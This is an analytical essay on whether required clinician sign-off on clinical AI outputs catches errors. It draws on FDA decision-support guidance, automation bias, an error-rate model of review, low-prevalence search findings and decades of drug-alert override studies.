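# Does mandatory human sign-off on clinical AI produce real oversight?

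## What sign-off rules require and what they are meant to achieve

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft notes, read scans, warn about drugs and estimate how likely a patient is to get worse. For much of this software, a doctor, nurse or other clinician must review the output and approve it before it takes effect or enters the patient's record. The recorded approval is called the sign-off, and the arrangement is usually called "human in the loop" or "clinician in the loop". David Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) note in *Clinician in the loop*, an article in *The BMJ*, that the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend some version of it.

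Suppose a family doctor sees a patient about knee pain and uses an AI scribe, software that listens to the consultation and drafts the clinical note. The draft lists a blood thinner among the patient's medicines, although she had mentioned that she stopped taking it in the spring. The doctor clicks "sign". The line about the blood thinner is now the doctor's own statement, and the next clinician who prescribes for the patient will act on it. Fora Soft's *Human-in-the-loop*, an entry in a software vendor's glossary, describes the signature as converting "probabilistic output into an accountable clinical act".

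*Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, a set of recommendations on text-generating AI, calls on a qualified clinician to review, critically evaluate, edit and validate every clinically relevant output, and to take full responsibility for it. A signature is therefore meant to certify that the clinician has checked the text against the patient's case and accepts responsibility for it. In practice it guarantees only that someone is responsible, because it looks the same whether the clinician read carefully for four minutes or signed after four seconds.

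### What reaches the signer

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific warnings, scores or recommendations. Drug warnings have been around longest. When a clinician orders a medicine, a message may appear about an allergy or a dangerous combination with something the patient already takes. The clinician then changes the order or overrides the warning. An override is any decision to go against a system's warning or recommendation. Risk scores are less obtrusive. They are numbers in the patient's record that estimate the chance of, say, a serious infection. A third kind of output is an image finding, such as a mark on an ultrasound picture beside a lump that may be cancer.

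Newer systems give the clinician complete drafts of visit notes or replies to patients' messages. For prescription renewals, software can compare the request with the patient's record and prepare an approval for someone to confirm. Regulation of clinical AI is patchy. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe radiology AI as regulated medical device software, emergency-department risk scores as often built in-house and unregulated, and generative AI in primary care as often general-purpose and unregulated.

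A drug warning interrupts what the clinician was about to do, so the quickest way to continue is to dismiss it. With a drafted note, it is quickest to accept the draft, because the note is part of the work the clinician has to finish.

### Three jobs for one signature

People who defend sign-off usually expect a trained person to catch the software's errors before they harm a patient. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence (2026)* reports a pilot of AI-drafted reports in which clinicians remained the official authors. It found what it calls an "accountability paradox": professional responsibility obliged the clinicians to verify everything, however accurate the AI was. Hospitals often buy these tools to save clinicians' time, but thorough checking uses up the time saved. AHRQ, the U.S. government's agency for research on health care quality, infers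 that clinicians may review AI outputs less carefully in order to save time.

A signature also names a responsible person, even if nobody has read what was signed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found thirteen papers that agreed the clinician remains responsible when AI takes part in care. Two others pointed to a tension in that view, since vendors, developers and workflow designers increasingly shape the decision. A doctor interviewed for a British study, *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, raised a similar concern. The doctor mentioned being the one who signs the treatment orders, then asked of wrong AI advice, "how much of that blame falls on the developers?" Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that by October 2026 American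 provider groups were lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of medical devices built on generative AI.

In the United States, a clinician's review can also help keep a product out of medical device regulation, which may otherwise require the maker to get FDA clearance or approval before selling it. Patients, and probably many doctors, are less familiar with this purpose of sign-off than with the others.

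### The FDA's independent-review criterion

Congress created this route in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which removed certain software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA explains how it reads the law in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it published on 6 January 2026 and reissued on 29 January, replacing a version from 2022. The guidance does not bind anyone, but it tells developers where the agency means to look. Decision-support software escapes device status only if it meets all four of these criteria:

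1. It does not analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyze or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to patients or their families.
4. Its purpose includes enabling that professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

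The law addresses human review in the fourth criterion. To help developers meet it, the FDA recommends that they state the software's intended use and patients, list the inputs it needs, and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The output should also alert the clinician to anything missing or unusual in the patient's data.

All of these are properties of the product and its label, and the criterion concerns whether review is possible. The FDA adds that some developers may need usability testing, but its recommendations for this criterion do not include measuring how often clinicians in a working hospital open the explanation or how often they reject bad advice. In its worked examples, the agency assumes that the professional is "expected to have sufficient time and training".

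The FDA's revised guidance does make one major allowance for time pressure. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion because the clinician probably won't have time to review its recommendation. The 2022 guidance placed this limit under the third criterion. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, says the move leaves the agency's overall approach unchanged and that the FDA still has not explained which decisions count as time-critical. The FDA's examples tie urgency to the patient's condition. The guidance has no category for time pressure caused by workload, although a doctor with ninety routine messages to approve before dinner may have just as little time for each.

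The 2026 revision also loosened the rule on treatment recommendations. Previously, exempt software could offer only a list of them, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Software that gives a single specific recommendation still fails the third criterion and is still legally a device. But the FDA now intends not to enforce the device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The examples below come from the guidance and from *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a slide presentation that two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), gave in March.

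| What the software does | FDA's position | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Warns of drug interactions and allergies | Not a device, if the clinician can review the basis | Matches the record to accepted reference information |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use | Device rules not enforced | Fails only the third criterion |
| Drafts a report summary and a diagnostic recommendation from a radiologist's written findings | Device rules not enforced | Fails only the third criterion |
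| Drafts the same report but reads the image itself | Regulated device | Analyzes a medical image |
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart attack and similar events | Device rules not enforced | Fails only the third criterion |
| Predicts the same risk for the next 24 hours | Regulated device | Leaves too little time for review |
| Sounds an alarm for stroke or sepsis | Regulated device | Gives a specific, time-critical directive |

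The FDA specifies that a professional should have "reviewed, revised, and finalized" the output of the report-drafting software, so sign-off is part of how the agency describes a product it has decided not to regulate. Review alone does not exempt software from regulation, though. Software that turns a patient's scans into a radiation treatment plan remains a device even when a clinician reviews the plan, because it analyzes images.

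Allowing software to give a single recommendation may also make review harder, because the clinician can approve it without having to choose among options. AHRQ warns of a related problem, functional fixedness, in which a plausible AI diagnosis makes clinicians less likely to consider rarer alternatives even when the case calls for it. The FDA's condition that only one option be appropriate is meant to address this, but the software can still be wrong about a particular patient, and the reviewer is there to find such errors.

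### Reflexive acceptance and reflexive rejection

The FDA bases its reading of the fourth criterion on automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated output, or the absence of one, when other available information shows it is wrong. The agency distinguishes errors of commission, where the clinician follows incorrect advice, as the doctor who signs for the discontinued blood thinner does, from errors of omission, where the clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. An emergency physician makes an error of omission by relaxing about a feverish patient because the sepsis alarm did not sound. The FDA holds that urgency makes the bias worse, citing only a paper that M.L. Cummings presented at an aeronautics conference in 2004. The claim is plausible, and AHRQ likewise names time pressure and heavy workload, but one paper is weak support for a rule that now covers so much medical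 software.

Alert fatigue has the opposite effect. After seeing many unhelpful warnings, people pay less attention to all warnings, including correct ones. A clinician who has dismissed thirty pointless drug interaction warnings in one morning is likely to dismiss the next one even if it matters.

The same clinician can dismiss a correct warning and, minutes later, sign a draft note that is wrong. Both habits are fairly sensible, because most of the earlier warnings were useless and most of the earlier drafts were fine. But they make the override rate, the share of warnings or recommendations that clinicians override, hard to interpret, since it counts wise and foolish overrides alike. A high rate might mean that doctors are vigilant and the system is bad, or that the system is good and doctors are careless. A low rate could reflect excellent software or clinicians who have stopped reading.

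Judging sign-off as a safeguard requires knowing which AI outputs were correct. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer detects and corrects. The wrong-correction rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes for the worse. Efforts to improve one rate can worsen the other. For example, telling clinicians to distrust the software may raise the catch rate, but it may also lead them to change more correct outputs for the worse.

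### The dispute over clinician review

Two articles in leading medical journals attacked human sign-off within a month of each other in 2026. Writing in *The BMJ* in May, Toro-Tobon and colleagues begin with an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. To override it, the doctor must write a justification, reassure the patient and forgo the biopsy. If the algorithm turns out to be right, the patient suffers and the doctor faces liability for the delay. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object mainly that sign-off requires people already at the limits of their time and attention to care for patients while also reliably detecting errors in complex systems whose workings they cannot see. They call this a "fragile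 assumption" and argue that relying on it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

The case shows that the burden of disagreeing with the machine falls on the person who disagrees, however skilled they are. Because the case is constructed, it can't show how often doctors defer to the machine.

Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues went further in *The Lancet* in June, arguing that human oversight of medical AI works more as "symbolic reassurance" than as protection. *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026), which reproduces their summary and some extracts, quotes them on clinicians deferring to algorithms even when other information conflicts with the output. They also argue that AI can amplify existing inequities on a huge scale, and that a review model built around a single neutral reviewer misses harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.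 This may be their best argument, because giving reviewers more time would not fix the problem. If a tool underestimates risk in one group of patients by a few points, each score can look reasonable to the doctor who signs it, and the fault appears only when someone compares hundreds of scores. Abulibdeh and colleagues think oversight that relies on a constantly available human is unrealistic in poorer countries, where one clinician may care for enormous numbers of patients, and may even add risk. They want liability to move toward the organizations that design and deploy the tools, and communities to have the authority to suspend harmful ones.

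Professional bodies base the case for sign-off on what the clinician knows. In *Human Judgment in the Age of Clinical AI*, the announcement of a policy forum, the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) argues that without human involvement health care loses "its primary safety mechanism: contextual judgment under uncertainty". The reasoning is strong, because software works from the data it receives, while the clinician may have felt the lump or may know that this patient never admits to pain. Nobody else in the process is in a position to notice that a generally sound recommendation is wrong for this patient. The American Medical Association (AMA) likewise told a Senate committee that physicians must review and validate AI outputs and that their expertise "cannot be substituted". *The 5R's of large language model-assisted diagnosis*, a framework for hospital doctors, adds that trainees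 who get instant diagnoses from a machine may never learn to reason for themselves, and that active review keeps them practicing.

Patients seem to agree. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients considered it necessary for the endoscopist to oversee the AI. The survey is evidence of what patients expect, but not of whether endoscopists catch the AI's mistakes.

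The thyroid case supports both sides. Only the endocrinologist's own examination can prevent a needless biopsy, as AMIA would predict, but the arrangement makes that examination hard to act on. In its *Proposed Policy Positions*, AMIA says that "Clinician checks output" is not enough, because a clinician has so little information in a single encounter. It wants human oversight at four points: design, clinical use, an institution's decision whether to deploy the tool, and later monitoring and updating. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarizes a commentary by Davy van de Sande and colleagues with similar demands. They argue that human judgment protects patients only if the clinician knows the system, has time to assess its outputs, has authority to challenge them and can intervene in practice. Review of a specific output for a specific patient is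 meaningful under roughly those conditions.

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that clinical judgment has some value and that a click is not sufficient. They disagree about how much credit a product should get for having a clinician review its output. AMIA reports that decision support which passes through a clinician is "generally seen as lower risk" than software that acts on its own, and it would reserve the strictest regulation for the latter. The FDA is weighing a similar idea for generative AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes an FDA discussion paper that would rate each device on how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. A tool that needs a signature would presumably rate as less independent, but it deserves little credit for that if the people signing catch few of its errors.

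## A simple model of when review reduces errors

*Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Olawade, Plabon and colleagues, 2026) is a narrative review of research from 2018 to 2025 and doesn't pool the studies' results. It concludes that AI with human oversight produces fewer medical errors than either automated AI or clinicians working without AI. That may be true of many tools, but it can't be true of all of them, because reviewers sometimes change a correct output.

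### Counting errors before and after review

Let e be the AI's error rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong before anyone looks at them. Let s be the catch rate and f the wrong-correction rate. The reviewer misses a share (1 − s) of the wrong outputs and spoils a share f of the correct ones, so the share of outputs still wrong after review is

e(1 − s) + (1 − e)f

Without review the share is simply e. Review therefore reduces errors only if

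e × s > (1 − e) × f

The left side is the errors that review removes, and the right side is the errors it adds. Rearranging gives a break-even error rate of f / (s + f). If the AI is wrong less often than that, review adds more errors than it removes.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models a worker who is paid to check AI output. The model includes an error rate and a catch rate but omits f, the rate of wrong corrections, so checking can never make the output worse. That simplification is reasonable for a paper about pay, but a model of sign-off also needs to count the errors that reviewers introduce.

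*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured, outside medicine, how often human judgment would correct an AI's errors and how often it would introduce new ones. An AI model and groups of three paid raters separately answered 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The AI got 65.3% right. The raters were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Replacing every AI answer with the raters' answer would have fixed more than a third of the AI's errors but lowered accuracy to 62.5%. Shi and colleagues chose questions that both people and AI often get wrong, so these rates are much higher than one would expect in a clinic.

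In another non-medical test, *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. If they had changed every rating they disagreed with, and had replaced every wrong rating they changed with the right one, review would have reduced errors only for an AI that was wrong more than about 19% of the time.

### A thousand outputs

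Suppose clinicians review 1,000 outputs from a tool that is wrong 5% of the time. They catch 60% of the errors and change 1% of the correct outputs to wrong ones. The vendor then improves the tool until it is wrong only 0.5% of the time, and the share of errors clinicians catch falls to 40%. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Original tool | Improved tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 50 | 5 |
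| Errors caught | 30 | 2 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 3 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 9.5 | 9.95 |
| Wrong after review | 29.5 | 12.95 |

Review cuts the original tool's errors from 50 to 29.5, but it raises the improved tool's errors from 5 to about 13. Even with review, patients are better off with the improved tool than with the original one, but they would be better off still if nobody reviewed the improved tool's output.

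Review makes the improved tool's results worse mainly because the tool makes so few errors that the outcome depends almost entirely on f, the share of correct outputs the clinician spoils. The lower catch rate matters less. A clinician who caught all five of the tool's errors but spoiled 1% of its correct outputs would leave about ten wrong, compared with five without review. At a catch rate of 40%, review breaks even only if the clinician spoils no more than about one correct output in 500.

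Clinicians may well change fewer outputs as a tool gets better, which would reduce the damage from wrong corrections. At the extreme, a doctor who signs everything unread has a catch rate and a wrong-correction rate of zero, so sign-off leaves the number of errors at five.

### Adding harm and time

Counting errors gives a misspelled street name the same weight as a tenfold overdose. Multiplying each side of the condition by the average harm its errors cause corrects for this. With the improved tool, review removes 2 errors and adds 9.95, so it reduces total harm if an AI error does more than about five times as much harm as a reviewer's wrong change. For example, if an AI error does 10 units of harm and a wrong change does 1, the total is 5 × 10 = 50 without review and 3 × 10 + 9.95, or about 40, with it.

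Weighting errors by seriousness can also count against review. With the original tool, review removes 30 errors and adds 9.5, so it does net harm if the errors it adds are, on average, more than about three times as serious as those it removes. That could happen if clinicians mostly fixed wording and occasionally deleted a correct warning. Even a favorable weighting assumes that reviewers catch serious errors as often as trivial ones. If the two errors they catch are typos and the three they miss are wrong doses, the 10-to-1 weighting above gives the wrong answer.

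Reviewing 1,000 outputs at 30 seconds each also takes eight hours and twenty minutes, a clinician's whole working day. For the original tool, that is about 24 minutes per error prevented, after subtracting the errors that review adds, which is a short time to spend preventing a wrong dose. For the improved tool, it is more than four hours per error caught, even before that subtraction.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper about software that reads financial documents, gives a rule for weighing the time review takes against the harm from errors. Review is worthwhile only if it lowers the error rate, counting any errors it introduces, by more than the cost of a review divided by the loss from one error. For the original tool, the net reduction is 2.05 percentage points, so an error must cost at least 49 times as much as a review. The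 paper concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every field of a document. The same reasoning is an argument against requiring the same sign-off for a chemotherapy dose and a flu shot reminder.

Thirty seconds may not buy a 60% catch rate, however. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search with diminishing returns:

s = 1 − exp(−t / k)

Here t is the time spent checking and k is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. To catch 60% of errors in 30 seconds, k must be about 33 seconds, which might be true of a wrong name at the top of a letter. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, because the clinician has to open old lab results, a 30-second check catches fewer than 10%. Even for easy errors, raising the catch rate from 60% to 90% would take about 75 seconds per output, or 21 hours for the thousand.

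### Why the catch rate may fall as errors get rarer

Some of the decline is sensible. Lijo calculates how long a reviewer should check if a missed error takes ten hours to put right, a caught one takes ten minutes, and finding it takes five minutes on average. Below an error rate of about 0.85%, checking isn't worth the time. Above it, the best policy leaves a final error rate of 0.85% however good the tool is, so a better tool saves time but doesn't improve quality. On these numbers, reviewers should ideally catch about 83% of errors when the tool is wrong 5% of the time, but only 15% when it is wrong 1% of the time. Lijo's model leaves out wrong corrections, which would make checking even less worthwhile.

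Rewards for good results also do less to encourage checking as AI improves. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay depends only on whether the final output is correct, the pay needed to keep people checking grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. With a fixed reward per correct result, a tenfold drop in the error rate raises the minimum pay tenfold. Doctors are not paid for each correct sign-off, but other rewards and penalties that depend on the final result probably weaken in a similar way, because a careless reviewer of a very accurate tool will nearly always be right.

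These calculations assume that people know how good the tool is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that people who overrate an AI reduce their own effort too much, so over some range of AI capability, a more capable AI makes the joint result worse.

People who are trying to look carefully also miss more when there is less to find. The best clinical evidence for this low-prevalence effect comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. Over nine months they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the normal screening work of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists. About 1% of the cases the radiologists read had cancer, and they missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer,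 and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two readings differed in more than prevalence, because the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study. People would presumably try harder for apparently real patients, but the radiologists did worse in the clinic. False alarms were also less common there, 20% against 27%, though the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, rarity lowers f as well as s, and my improved-tool example is too pessimistic about wrong corrections.

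*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes three reasons people miss more targets when targets are rare. They stop searching sooner, they demand stronger evidence before calling something a target, and their eyes are drawn less to features that targets share. Earlier researchers tried showing people which parts of an image they had not looked at and making them wait before answering, but neither removed the effect.

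A related problem is vigilance decline, in which attention fades over a long watch. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use brief signals that an observer can miss by looking away, whereas a screening image stays up until the radiologist moves on. A nurse watching monitors faces the vigilance problem, but a doctor signing notes is closer to the radiologist, because the whole draft stays on the screen for as long as the doctor wants to look.

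A second signature may not reduce errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. Voting helps when most individuals are right, but here most were wrong in the same direction.

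All of this evidence concerns people looking for disease or for targets on a screen, so applying it to errors in AI drafts is an inference. It is still a good reason to distrust catch rates from experiments with many planted errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment in which the supposed AI gave wrong advice in 12 of 40 cases, and cautions against applying the experiment's figures to practice. Reviewers who meet an error in every third or fourth case have much more reason to stay alert than those who meet one in 200.

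### Shared blind spots and missing data

The catch rate is the clinician's accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong. These are often hard for everyone, so the catch rate can be well below the clinician's overall accuracy. Shi and colleagues' raters were right on 62.5% of all questions but on only 36.7% of those the AI got wrong. When the raters could see the AI's suggestions, their accuracy on the questions it got wrong fell to 20.6%. They did better on the questions it got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%. The comparison was observational, but it shows how overall accuracy can stay stable while reviewers correct far fewer of the AI's errors.

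*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) likewise found that people and language models tend to err together on prediction tasks. Prompting the models to make different mistakes from people turned the correlation between human and model errors negative in only one of twelve combinations of task and prompt.

Missing data is a more ordinary cause. Suppose another hospital stopped a patient's blood thinner and never sent the discharge letter. The AI reads the record and lists the drug, and the doctor checks the list against the same record and finds a match. The catch rate for this kind of error is zero, however long the doctor looks. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) supports the general point mathematically: the more the human's information overlaps with the AI's, the narrower the range of AI ability in which the pair does better than either alone.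 AMIA's argument for contextual judgment is therefore strongest when the signer has examined or spoken to the patient, and much weaker when they are clearing a queue of drafts about patients someone else saw.

### What override and agreement rates leave out

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, lists override rates among the things to monitor after deployment. Hospitals can collect these rates easily but can't tell from them whether review works, because overrides include both errors the reviewer corrects and errors the reviewer introduces. Ignoring changes that replace one wrong answer with another, the override rate is the sum of the two, e × s + (1 − e) × f, while the benefit of review is the difference, e × s − (1 − e) × f.

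Take the tool that is wrong 50 times in 1,000, and two clinicians who each change 40 of its outputs:

| | Careful reader | Random changer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs corrected | 38 | 2 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 2 | 38 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Agreement rate | 96% | 96% |
| Wrong after review | 14 | 86 |

A dashboard of override rates can't distinguish the clinician who changes 40 outputs at random from the other clinician, because their rates are identical. A higher rate wouldn't show that review was reducing errors either. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) tested AI models as reviewers. A model checking its own answers detected more errors than any other reviewer, but its accuracy didn't improve significantly. It also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and only 15% of its rejections led to a repair.

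A record of agreement does not show whether the doctor reached the same diagnosis as the AI independently or clicked without reading. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers cannot infer reliance on the AI when a person's initial decision already matched its advice.

Both rates become useful once someone has checked which outputs were right. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, recommend monitoring both overrides and how often clinicians agree with erroneous advice. They cite a study of 16 Kenyan clinics in which reviewers found harmful AI recommendations in 115 of 1,469 visits, and 67 of those recommendations reached the final notes. This suggests that clinicians caught roughly 42% of the harmful advice, though some recommendations may have been left out for other reasons. The catch rate can't be calculated from the overall override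 rate alone.

Splitting the results can also separate the reviewer's performance from the tool's. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers whose first reader was an AI with those whose first reader was a human. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading came from the AI. But final accuracy was lower with the AI, 80.8% against 85.0%, because its first readings included more false alarms.

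### Where the four conditions enter the model

Duke Health's summary gives four conditions for meaningful oversight: knowledge, time, authority and practical ability to intervene. These mostly affect the catch rate. To catch an error, the clinician has to notice it, decide to act on it and act before it does harm. A clinician who notices 80% of errors but corrects only three quarters of those has a catch rate of 60%.

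Time affects the chance of noticing an error, as in Lijo's formula, and it also counts against review in the calculation. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* (Yu, 2026) calls the time condition "cognitive space", which is a better name because a doctor can have five free minutes and no attention left. Authority affects whether noticing leads to a correction. The endocrinologist in the thyroid case noticed the problem at once, but acting on it was difficult. Practical ability to intervene affects whether the correction comes in time. A doctor who spots a wrong dose after the pharmacy has dispensed it is too late to prevent the error.

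Knowledge of the system can improve both rates. A clinician who knows that an AI scribe tends to carry forward discontinued medicines will check for those first, which raises s. If the clinician also knows that the scribe is nearly always right about allergies, they will hesitate before changing an allergy entry, which lowers f. Authority to change outputs doesn't improve both rates, because it makes correct outputs easier to change as well as wrong ones. For a tool that is wrong once in 200 outputs, knowing when to leave an output unchanged may matter more than any of the other conditions.

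## Drug-safety alerts: what decades of override records show

Hospitals were recording how clinicians respond to drug warnings long before anyone signed an AI-drafted note. Clinicians override most of these warnings, but researchers who reviewed patients' charts found that many of the overrides were right. The share that were right varied enormously with the type of alert. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that clinicians fail to review what software shows them.

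### From the order to the override click

Suppose a hospital doctor orders the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient who already takes warfarin, a blood thinner. When the doctor signs the order, software checks it against the patient's recorded medicines, allergies, age and kidney function, using a library of rules that is usually from an outside company. One rule flags this combination because the two drugs together make bleeding much more likely. A box naming the interaction opens over the order screen and stays there until the doctor responds. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, calls this kind of alert interruptive. A passive alert appears on the screen but needs no response.

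The doctor can cancel the order, change it, or override the alert by keeping the order as it is. Some systems then ask the doctor to type a reason for the override or pick one from a menu. According to *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 studies, the most common reasons are "will monitor" and that the patient has tolerated the drug before. Either reason could reflect a careful decision, but it is also a quick way to close the alert. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, cite researchers who looked for the promised monitoring and found evidence of it in only 36% of cases.

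### Why there are so many warnings

The vendors that write the alert rules have little reason to be selective. A vendor that removes a warning may be sued if a patient then comes to harm, whereas an unnecessary warning has no consequences for the vendor and takes a few seconds of the prescriber's time. *Clinical decision support systems could be modified*, an analysis of product liability law, reports that vendors sharply limit changes to their alerts because they fear lawsuits. It concludes that this fear is excessive, since more selective warnings would not carry a high risk of litigation.

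Too many warnings can also shift legal risk to the prescriber. Greenberg and Ridgely (2011), in *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk*, note that excessive alerts may make malpractice claims more likely against physicians who ignore them or turn them off. In *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability*, Ridgely and Greenberg (2012) called for an optimized list of drug interactions that deserve a warning, which the market had not produced. The same alert protects the vendor and exposes the doctor to liability, much as a required signature can protect a developer and expose the signer.

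Government incentives added to the volume of alerts in the United States. AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* describes a 2009 law that rewarded hospitals and doctors for adopting certified electronic records. To meet the program's second stage, they had to keep drug-interaction and allergy checks on for the whole reporting period. The share of non-federal acute care hospitals with certified records rose from 59% to 97% between 2013 and 2014. Most hospitals needed ready-made products, which fit local practice less well than the systems a few leading hospitals had built and tested themselves. Hussain and colleagues note that hospitals that want to switch alerts off also face pressure from patient-safety groups.

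Drug-safety systems issue many alerts for each injury they prevent. Pharmaceutical Press cites an American analysis of 279,476 prescriptions that triggered an alert. The alerts probably prevented 402 adverse drug events (injuries caused by a medicine), 49 of them potentially serious. That is one event for about every 700 prescriptions with an alert, and one potentially serious event for about every 5,700. Prescribers would presumably have prevented more by following more of the good warnings, but someone who sees hundreds of alerts between useful ones has little reason to expect the next one to be useful.

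### How many overrides are mistakes

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts and reported a pooled override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The review is a November 2025 preprint that does not seem to have appeared in a journal. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern by direct observation in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, where prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital overrode 69% of 199 alerts.

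The share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate varied far more, from 3.2% to over 90% across the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues collected. At the pooled override rate, clinicians would have wrongly dismissed about three of every 100 alerts at the low end and about 72 at the high end. Only five of the 44 studies assessed patient outcomes.

Differences between alert types explain part of this spread. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019) summarizes a study by Nanji and colleagues of one teaching hospital, where clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts over three years. They overrode 73.3% of the allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. Reviewers judged about 60% of overrides appropriate overall. They judged nearly all overrides of duplicate-drug and allergy alerts appropriate, but only 26.4% of overrides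 of age-based suggestions and 2.2% of overrides of suggestions based on kidney function.

The first two columns of figures below are Nanji's results from *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. The last column is calculated from them.

| Alert type | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Correct alerts overridden, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 81.9% | 96.5% | 14% |
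| Drug interaction | 68.2% | 62.0% | 45% |
| Duplicate drug | 51.9% | 98.0% | 2% |

For every 100 interaction alerts, clinicians overrode 68 and accepted 32. Reviewers judged 38% of the overrides inappropriate, so clinicians dismissed about 26 correct alerts. If all 32 accepted alerts were also correct, clinicians dismissed 26 of 58 correct alerts, or 45%. The share is higher if some of the accepted alerts were wrong. This assumes that the overrides the reviewers examined were typical of the rest.

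Clinicians overrode allergy alerts more often than interaction alerts, but far fewer of those overrides were mistakes. At least 45% of interaction-alert overrides were wrong, which is a serious failure of review. A manager who ranked the three alert types by override rate would try to fix allergy alerts first to make clinicians more careful, even though the dangerous lapses involved interaction alerts. Allergy alerts do need fixing, but the reason is that so many of them are useless.

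Doctors' override decisions can look better because their alerts have become worse. In the intensive care units of one Boston hospital, reviewers judged 27% of kidney-alert overrides appropriate in 2009–2011 and 87.5% in 2016–2017, while the override rate for these alerts rose from 74% to 97%. Between the two periods, the hospital replaced its own tailored system with a commercial one, and the number of alerts rose about fivefold. Half of the kidney-alert overrides in the later study concerned minerals such as potassium and magnesium, which the old system had not flagged. Doctors were right to dismiss those alerts, so the share of appropriate overrides rose without any evidence that doctors were reading alerts more carefully.

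When a more selective system issues mostly good alerts, most overrides will be mistakes. In *Clinical Usefulness of Drug-Disease Interaction Alerts from a Clinical Decision Support System*, Poly, Islam and Li studied a product that issued alerts on fewer than 3% of prescriptions at a Taipei hospital. Physicians overrode only 38.7% of the alerts, but reviewers judged just 2.2% of those overrides appropriate. The authors are affiliated with the product's vendor and two of them did the reviewing, so the 2.2% figure may understate the share of overrides that were appropriate.

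In their counts by department, physicians accepted 643 alerts but changed the drug in only 72 of those cases. The other 571 would look like successful oversight on a chart of acceptance rates, although the drug stayed the same.

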